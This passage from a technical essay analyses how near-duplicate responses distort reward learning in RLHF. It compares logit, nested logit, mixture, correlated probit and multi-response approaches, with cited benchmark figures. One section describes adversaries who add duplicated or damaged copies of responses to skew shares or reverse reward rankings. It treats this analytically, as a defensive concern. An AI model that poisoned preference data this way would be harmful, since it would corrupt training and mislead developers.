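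Procaccia and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by limiting how much scores can change instead of requiring the same winner. Two nearly tied responses can still swap places. With β at 0.1, changing the score gap between two responses by only 0.1 multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7.

#### Responses that appear only once

The theorem assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but developers often generate new responses for each query and never use them again. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single response, although some of the groups might be near-duplicates of each other.

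Their Paris study had many responses to a single prompt, whereas ordinary preference data have only a few responses to each of many prompts. If a prompt has just two responses and the developer calculates weights separately for each prompt, the weights multiply its only comparison by a constant. This changes how much the prompt counts in training, but it can't correct for an excess of one kind of response across the dataset.

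Weights inside the choice formula don't have this problem, because they depend only on the responses in the query. Computing them requires a reliable way to measure how similar those responses are, but no earlier comparisons of them.

#### Deliberate duplication

Someone might also add near-duplicates on purpose. Berriaud and colleagues study this in online news feeds, where a campaign can post many versions of one message. If a feed has 100 posts and chooses among them at random, adding 900 versions of a message gives the campaign 90% of what users see. The weights described above cap the campaign's share at a level that doesn't depend on how many versions it posts.

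The limit is the total weight that posts near the original message had before the attack, plus a term that grows with the spread of the new versions. If the thresholds are evenly spaced up to a maximum of α, the original set has m posts, and every new version is within a distance ρ of the original message, this term is 2m²ρ/α. With four posts and ρ at 1% of α, it is 0.32. With 100 posts it is 200, which makes the limit meaningless because a share can't exceed 1. The guarantee is more useful for a short query than for a large feed. An attacker can also avoid the limit by writing messages that are less alike. Berriaud and colleagues argue that no single cutoff can reliably separate duplicates from independent messages, because AI can produce versions with any degree of similarity.

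In RLHF where annotators pick a single response, duplicating a response lowers its score, so an attacker would instead add copies of the responses they wanted to defeat. Giving copies less weight in the choice formula would prevent this if the weighting method could detect them.

But the weights also give the attacker a new way to cause the reversal they were meant to prevent. Suppose a query contains y1 and y3, which get 60% and 40% of the picks. The attacker adds a damaged version of y3 that is close to it in the embedding but that nobody picks. The shares stay the same, but y3's weight falls to 1/2, so the model must give y3 a higher score to fit its 40%. The exponential of that score is now proportional to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for y1, so y3 scores higher than y1 by ln(4/3).

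This could happen without an attacker. If a model often writes botched versions of short answers, those versions would reduce the weight of the good short answers in the same queries and so raise the good answers' reward. To prevent this, the developer would have to reduce a response's weight only for neighbours that annotators value about equally, but the distance between embeddings doesn't show which neighbours those are.

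## Choice models that allow for similar responses

A developer could use a choice model that estimates from people's choices which responses they treat as substitutes, instead of measuring the distance between texts. Replacing the logit formula with another that uses the same scores won't achieve this, because one score per response contains no information about similarity.

### Why one score per response is not enough

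Suppose a population has equal numbers of dog lovers, cat lovers and parrot lovers. Everyone prefers their own favourite and is indifferent among the other pets. The possible responses are "dog", "cat", "feline" and "parrot", and every pair of them ties. Between "dog" and "cat", for example, the dog lovers and cat lovers balance each other and the parrot lovers split evenly. Queries with three responses do not all come out even:

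| Query | dog | cat | third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, parrot | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| dog, cat, feline | 4/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 |

In the second query, all the dog lovers pick "dog", and the parrot lovers choose at random, so a third of them pick "dog" too. In total, 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9 of the population picks "dog".

If a choice model uses only the scores and predicts a tie between two responses only when their scores are equal, all four responses must have the same score, because every pair ties. Both queries then consist of three responses with equal scores, so the model must predict the same probabilities for both. At least one prediction will be wrong, whatever formula the model uses.

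This matters for Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, which Tang and Feng proposed for training on picks and rankings from larger queries. The framework extends DPO to other choice models by replacing their scores with the same expression, β ln(π(y)/π0(y)). It assumes "reward sufficiency", meaning that the prompt and the set of responses affect the choice probabilities only through the responses' rewards. The pet example is impossible to fit under this assumption. Tang and Feng mention nested logit and probit as possible models, but both require information about which responses are similar, which a developer would have to supply separately from the rewards.

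#### A model built on a strict ranking

Tang and Feng tested the logit model and one called Mallows-RMJ, which assumes a central ranking of all responses. A response becomes less likely to be picked by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, for every response in the query that ranks above it:

P(y picked from Y) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)),

where d is the number of responses in the query that rank above y, and n is the size of the query.

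The argument about equal scores doesn't apply directly here, because a strict ranking has no ties. But without ties, the model can't fit the pet example, because it predicts that the higher-ranked of any two pets is chosen with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is always more than half.

Mallows-RMJ also fails on the standard example, according to the following calculation, which is not in the paper. The ranking that makes the picks most probable lists responses in order of how often annotators pick them, so y3 comes first. For training, Tang and Feng replace the ranking with scores and use a smooth loss. Apart from a factor that depends only on the prompt, the part of the average loss that compares y1 with y3 is

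0.3 + 0.1 / (1 + exp(r(y3) − r(y1))).

This loss keeps falling as y3's lead grows, so it keeps pushing the scores apart, though more and more weakly. The logit loss stops pushing them apart when y3's lead reaches 0.29.

Asking annotators to rank their top two doesn't help. The loss for a top-two ranking of three responses weights the comparison between first and second place twice as heavily as the comparison between second and third. Supporters of kind 2 place y3 first, so their preference between the kinds counts double. Kind 1 still needs support from more than two thirds of annotators, as it does with single picks.

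#### The benchmark results

Tang and Feng nevertheless report better results than DPO on several benchmarks. They had Llama 3 8B write five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, then trained it on choices among them. AI judges compared the trained model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical ones.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
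|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst response | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| DPO, all pairs from a top-two ranking | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | – |
| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst response | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Logit, one pick from five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

The top-two method beat ordinary DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by less than one point after the adjustment for length. Its lead on Arena-Hard disappeared when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Mallows-RMJ also did well with only two responses per query, so the loss function, not the larger queries, produced much of the improvement. Length-adjusted results on other base models were mixed, with the top-two method beating DPO by about 6 points on Mistral 7B and losing by about 2 on Gemma 2 9B.

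The training choices came from a single Skywork reward model, not from people. It scored all five responses to each prompt, and the researchers derived every pick and ranking from those scores. Because the scores are fixed, the picks are consistent, and near-duplicates can't split them and let a worse response win. The extra responses then help, since the best of five is usually better than the best of two. Training can therefore improve even though the choice model would fail on a divided population.

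The poor result for all pairs should be interpreted in the same way. Splitting rankings into pairs protects against a problem that arises when annotators disagree, and here they didn't disagree. But the result suggests that this protection can reduce performance. Training on all pairs also took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the top-two methods.

A reward model that takes all the responses in a query as input together, like the one Yang and colleagues built, can avoid the limits of giving each response a single score. It could learn to lower y1's score when y2 is present. The developer would then have to decide which of y1's scores to use when training the policy, since the policy generates one response at a time.

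### Nested logit

The simplest standard model that allows for similarity is the nested logit, which sorts responses into groups called nests. Each nest B has a total attraction of

A(B) = (Σ exp(r(y)/λ))^λ,

where the sum runs over the responses in the nest. The probability that a person picks something from B is A(B) divided by the sum of all the nests' attractions. Within the nest, the person chooses by a logit model with scores r(y)/λ.

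The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the nests make no difference and the model is the ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0, adding a near-duplicate takes picks almost entirely from the other responses in its nest.

In the standard example, y1 and y2 share a nest and y3 has its own. With equal scores for y1 and y2, the first nest's attraction is 2^λ · exp(r(y1)) and the second's is exp(r(y3)). Annotators pick kind 1 60% of the time, so

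2^λ · exp(r(y1) − r(y3)) = 0.6/0.4,

r(y1) − r(y3) = ln(3/2) − λ ln 2.

Kind 1 gets the higher score when λ is below ln(3/2)/ln 2, or about 0.585.

| λ | Score gap, kind 1 minus kind 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | −0.29 |
| 0.73 | −0.10 |
| 0.585 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +0.20 |
| close to 0 | +0.41 |

If a share p of people want kind 1, and the query has k1 responses of kind 1 and k2 of kind 2, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)) − λ ln(k1/k2). So the larger the imbalance, the smaller λ must be for the gap to have the right sign. In the Oppenheimer experiment, any λ below 0.77 would have given the right sign. With nine responses of kind 1, one of kind 2 and 60% of people wanting kind 1, λ would have to be below 0.18.

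When all the responses in a nest have equal scores, a nested logit makes the same correction as similarity weights with a coefficient of 1 − λ. The two methods differ when one response is much worse than its neighbours, like the botched copy of y3 that wrongly raised y3's score under similarity weights. In a nested logit, the copy gets a very low score and adds almost nothing to the nest's attraction, so y3's score barely changes.

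The nested logit can also fit the pet example. It reproduces every tie and both rows of the table if "cat" and "feline" share a nest, all scores are equal, and λ is 0.32. But when the query contains all four responses, the model predicts that 31% of people will pick "dog", while the true share is a third.

Like the coefficient on similarity weights, λ can't be estimated from a single query. The developer also needs to compare y1 with y3, or to compare responses within a nest. The log-odds between two responses in the same nest are (r(y1) − r(y2))/λ, which is larger than the difference between their scores. The factor of 1.37 that Bakshi and colleagues found in votes between versions of the same chatbot would correspond to a λ of about 0.73. In the standard example, y3 would still be ahead with this value, because y1 and y2 are much closer substitutes than two versions of a chatbot.

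Deciding which responses belong in the same nest is harder. The basic nested logit puts each response in only one nest, but a response may resemble one alternative in length and another in its conclusion.

### Mixtures of annotator types

A mixture model represents the groups of people instead of grouping the responses. If type k makes up a share η_k of the population and has its own scores r_k, then

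P(y picked from Y) = Σ η_k · exp(r_k(y)) / Σ exp(r_k(y′)),

where the outer sum runs over the types and the inner one over the responses in the query. Two types are enough to describe the standard example, and near-duplicates need no special treatment, because each type will score them alike.

The developer usually doesn't know who belongs to which type. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, estimate this during training with a method they call EM-DPO:

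1. Make one copy of the starting model for each type, and give the types equal shares.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's share times the probability that the type's policy gives to the annotator's choices.
3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities. Train each copy with DPO on all the choices, weighting every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.
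4. Repeat the last two steps.

The method produces a separate policy for each type. The developer chooses the number of types, and a bad initial grouping can lead to a poor solution.

#### Why pairs can't identify the types

Chidambaram and colleagues show that one pairwise choice per person isn't enough to identify the types, however many people take part. Their proof uses the ambiguity mentioned earlier, in which two halves of a population with exactly opposite tastes split every pair evenly, just as indifferent people would.

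Choices among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If half the population scored a short, a medium and a long answer −3, 0 and 3, and the other half scored them 3, 0 and −3, the short and long answers would each get about 47.6% of the picks and the medium answer about 4.7%. An indifferent population would pick each a third of the time.

The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Fox and colleagues. If each person chooses once from three or more responses, the choices of enough people determine the entire distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary between people. The features must vary freely from query to query, and the responses a person sees must be unrelated to that person's tastes. A technical condition also rules out distributions with too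 many extreme tastes.

The queries must vary because an ordinary logit with a single type fits the standard example's one query perfectly. The developer has no reason to suspect a second type until some queries contain a different mix of responses.

Asking each person to compare many pairs would also work, since the developer could then estimate that person's tastes directly. But the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of features, which is likely to be very large for text.

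#### Tests with simulated annotators

To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. These people chose among 990 short phrases about behaviour, and each made only one choice. The table shows how often the best of the trained policies predicted each personality's preferences.

| Training data and method | Personality 1 | Personality 2, its opposite | Personality 3 |
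|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Separate DPO with known personalities and much more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three responses helped with the two opposite personalities, as predicted, but the policies' results were still far from those with known personalities. Some of the improvement may have come simply from the extra information in a choice among three responses rather than two.

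In another test, simulated people from four countries each answered 32 pairwise polling questions. EM-DPO was slightly more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan, and slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. So even when each person supplies many choices, finding the types doesn't guarantee better predictions for every group.

#### Checking for lasting disagreement

Before fitting several annotator types, a developer could check whether they exist. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous pairwise choices can't distinguish lasting differences between people from random variation, or from forced choices by people with no preference. Asking the same person the same question twice can reveal the lasting differences.

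Suppose 60% of annotators always pick kind 1 and 40% always pick kind 2. Two randomly chosen annotators then disagree 48% of the time, while one annotator asked twice never changes their answer. If instead every annotator picks kind 1 with a probability of 60% each time, two annotators still disagree 48% of the time, but one annotator asked twice also changes their answer 48% of the time. The difference between the rate of disagreement and the rate of changed answers measures how much annotators' tendencies vary. Giving annotators the option not to choose shows how often they have no preference.

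Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and it assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. It would also miss some variation that matters for near-duplicates. For example, Debreu's listener may answer the same question differently from day to day, but on any given day will like two recordings of the same symphony about equally. A query with three responses tests for such variation more directly.

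### The correlated probit model

The correlated probit model needs neither nests nor a fixed number of types. It treats the population's rewards for n responses as a random vector X with a joint normal distribution:

X ~ N(μ, Σ).

Each person's rewards are one draw from this distribution, and the person picks the response with the highest reward. The vector μ contains the average rewards. The matrix Σ describes how much each reward varies between people and how the rewards are correlated. The rewards for y1 and y2 are positively correlated if people who like y1 more than average also tend to like y2 more than average.

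#### What pairs leave out

The probability that a person prefers response i to response j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / s_ij), with s_ij² = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and s_ij is the standard deviation of the difference in reward.

If all the average rewards are zero, the probability is Φ(0) = 1/2 for every pair, whatever the correlations, so pairwise choices contain no information about Σ. More generally, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any μ and any full-rank Σ, infinitely many other combinations of μ and Σ produce the same pairwise choice probabilities, even after the arbitrary zero point and scale of the rewards are fixed.

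The difficulty arises because the model has more unknowns than there are pairs of responses. Once the zero point and scale are fixed, three responses give four unknowns but only three pairs, and n responses give n − 2 more unknowns than pairs.

#### What choices among three add

When the average rewards are all equal, the probability that response 1 is the best of three has a simple formula:

P(1 is best) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

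where ρ is the correlation between X1 − X2 and X1 − X3. Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal variances, "dog" is independent of the other two, and the correlation between "cat" and "feline" is c. Then ρ = (1 + c)/2. If c is 0, "dog" gets a third of the picks, and as c approaches 1, its share approaches one half. The 4/9 in the pet example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. The share of people who pick "dog" thus reveals how similar "cat" and "feline" are to the people choosing, with no need to compare the texts.

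Under the same assumptions about variances and independence, the model gets the standard example right only if y1 and y2 are similar enough. If 40% of annotators pick y3, the model gives kind 1 the higher average reward when the correlation between y1 and y2 is above about 0.62, and gives y3 the higher average reward when the correlation is below that.

To recover μ and Σ in general, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues start with three responses. Only differences in reward affect choices, so they can represent each person as a point on a plane, and the population forms a bell-shaped cloud. Three lines, each marking where two responses tie, cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The pairwise shares determine how far the cloud's centre is from each line, relative to the cloud's width. The shares in the slices then determine the angles between the lines once the cloud is rescaled to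 be round, and those angles determine the cloud's original shape. For more than three responses, the researchers combine results from overlapping sets of three, using the pairs that the sets have in common to put the results on the same scale.

The proof uses the probability of each full ranking of three responses. Best-of-three picks provide these only in combination with pairwise choices, since

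P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is best of the three).

The shares of picks from a single three-response query give only two independent numbers, which is too few to determine four unknowns. A developer should therefore collect both pairwise comparisons and best-of-three picks, or ask annotators to rank three responses.

Multi-response queries contain the information needed to correct the error they cause. If annotators pick y3 40% of the time from all three responses, and also 40% of the time when y2 is missing, then adding y2 reduces only y1's share. Training only on pairs avoids the reversal in the standard example, but the similarity between y1 and y2 often can't be detected from pairwise data.

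#### How much data it takes

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates every entry of μ and Σ to within ε. The number of rankings it needs grows as n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve much on this dependence on n and ε, because each pair of responses has to appear together often enough to measure its correlation. Doubling the number of responses therefore requires about four times as much data.

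The guarantee also assumes that every ranking of any three responses has at least some positive probability γ. The bound includes a factor of γ^−24, so halving γ multiplies the bound by almost 17 million. Near-duplicates make γ small, because few people rank another response between them. In the standard example, nobody ranks y1 above y3 and y3 above y2, so γ is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. The bound is a worst case, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is weakest for the similar responses that cause the reversal.

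#### The experiments

The main experiments tested how well each model could predict a person's preference between two items, given that person's ranking of four others. The logit model can't use the ranking because it treats a person's choices as independent of one another. The next table gives median accuracy on simulated populations.

| Average rewards | Covariances | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best-of-three |
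|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | +1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| equal | random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| different | +1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| different | random | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| different | none | 70% | 66% | 70% |

In the first row, pairs contain no information, and only the model trained on choices among three does better than guessing. When average rewards differ, pairs can be almost as useful as choices among three. They still don't determine the correlations uniquely, but they can narrow them down enough for good predictions. When there are no correlations, a probit trained on pairs does worse than the logit because it fits correlations anyway.

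The researchers attribute the small gains on real data about sushi, jokes and films to strong average preferences, which the logit already captures. The correlations looked sensible. People who liked *Spider-Man* more than average also tended to like *Spider-Man 2* (correlation 0.56), while *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* had a correlation of −0.41.

The correlations made more difference in choosing a menu. The best two-item sushi menu under the logit model was two kinds of tuna. The correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion more but appeals to people who don't favour tuna. More people in the test group then found their favourite on the menu. Choosing several messages to suggest at once, as in the customer-service tool, is a similar problem.

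### From choice models to RLHF

None of these models can yet fully replace the logit in RLHF. The sushi study had a fixed menu that thousands of people ranked. In RLHF, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note, an item is a prompt together with a response, and a response that appears in only one query can't have its own row of correlations.

#### Learning similarity from text

To handle responses that no annotator has seen, a model has to predict the correlations between their rewards from the text. One way is to represent each response by a list of features and let the weights on those features vary from person to person. Responses with similar features then have correlated rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues analysed a linear model of this kind. With 1,000 features, however, a full description of how the weights vary together has about 500,000 entries, so a practical version would need a simpler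 structure.

There is still little evidence that this works. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues represented films by text embeddings instead of treating each as a separate item, the best-of-three probit did no better than the logit on any of the six film datasets. The embeddings may have lacked the information that matters to viewers, or there may have been little to gain from using the probit.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) studied how embeddings affect a standard reward model trained on pairs. They split the model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from responses that the embedding can't tell apart, and it shrinks as the embedding becomes more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as majority cycles, and it can grow as the embedding distinguishes more responses. On preference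 data for jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

With unlimited data and perfect fitting, a richer embedding shouldn't do worse overall, because a reward model can ignore the extra detail. The increase Dong and colleagues measured may therefore come from limited data or from the restrictions they place on scores. Their decomposition is still useful because it shows that a better embedding won't remove the need for a better choice model. In the standard example, the reversal occurs even if the embedding represents y1 and y2 identically.

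#### Reducing many tastes to one training signal

After fitting one of these models, the developer has to turn it into a reward for a single policy. For the correlated probit, an obvious candidate is μ, the average rewards. Because the distribution is normal, a majority prefers i to j exactly when μ_i is greater than μ_j, so using μ as the reward amounts to majority rule. For the same reason, the model can't represent a majority cycle, like the one among Ana, Bob and Carla, however much data it has.

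Mixture models can represent cycles, but their average rewards can be unstable. In the standard example, each type of annotator always picks its own kind of response, so the fitted score gap for each type grows without limit. The average then depends on when training stops and how strongly the developer penalises large scores.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid averaging. They define a type's regret as the reward it loses compared with its own best policy, and look for a single policy that minimises the largest regret of any type. On the simulated polls, the largest regret was 1.73, versus 3.18 for ordinary DPO. In the standard example, leaving aside the KL penalty, this rule produces an even mix of the two kinds. It would do the same if 90% of people wanted kind 1, because a type's regret doesn't depend on how many people belong to it.

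If the developer wants the average reward and knows the types, Shirali and colleagues offer a way to get it from pairs. One annotator of each type judges the same two responses, and the loss counts only the panels that agree unanimously. This works because, if each type follows a logit model,

P(all pick y1) / P(all pick y2) = exp(sum of the types' reward differences).

Using only unanimous panels may leave most of the data unused. If there are two types of annotator and each picks its preferred kind of response about 95% of the time, only about 9% of panels would be unanimous.

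Another option is to ask the same person to make the same comparison several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show how this helps. If p is the probability that a person picks the first response, their reward difference under the logit model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With d repeated comparisons, a developer can estimate the first d terms without bias, and the remaining terms shrink quickly. For a true difference of 1, the average estimate is 0.46 with one comparison, 0.69 with two and 0.93 with five. The number of repetitions needed to rank options by average reward grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages. Existing data still don't include enough repetitions. Aiyer and Shao note that one large set of chatbot votes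 had fewer than three votes per user, and those votes weren't repetitions of the same comparison.

#### Offering several responses

A developer could also let users choose among several responses instead of reducing everyone's tastes to one answer. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a policy that generates k responses independently and lets the user pick. They measure how often a randomly chosen user prefers at least one of the k to a single response from any competing policy. No method can guarantee a rate above k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two responses and 90% for nine, and they prove that a suitably trained policy can achieve this rate.

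Training for the majority's favourite doesn't achieve this. In the standard example, a policy that always writes kind 1 satisfies 60% of users, no matter how many responses it offers. A policy that writes kind 1 60% of the time and offers two responses satisfies

0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 76%

of users, which is the most that two independent responses from one policy can achieve. Offering one response of each kind would satisfy everyone, but Cai and Zheng point out that training a policy to write whole sets of responses is harder, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with their size.

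If the developer then uses people's picks from such sets for further training with the logit loss, near-duplicates can again cause the reversal.
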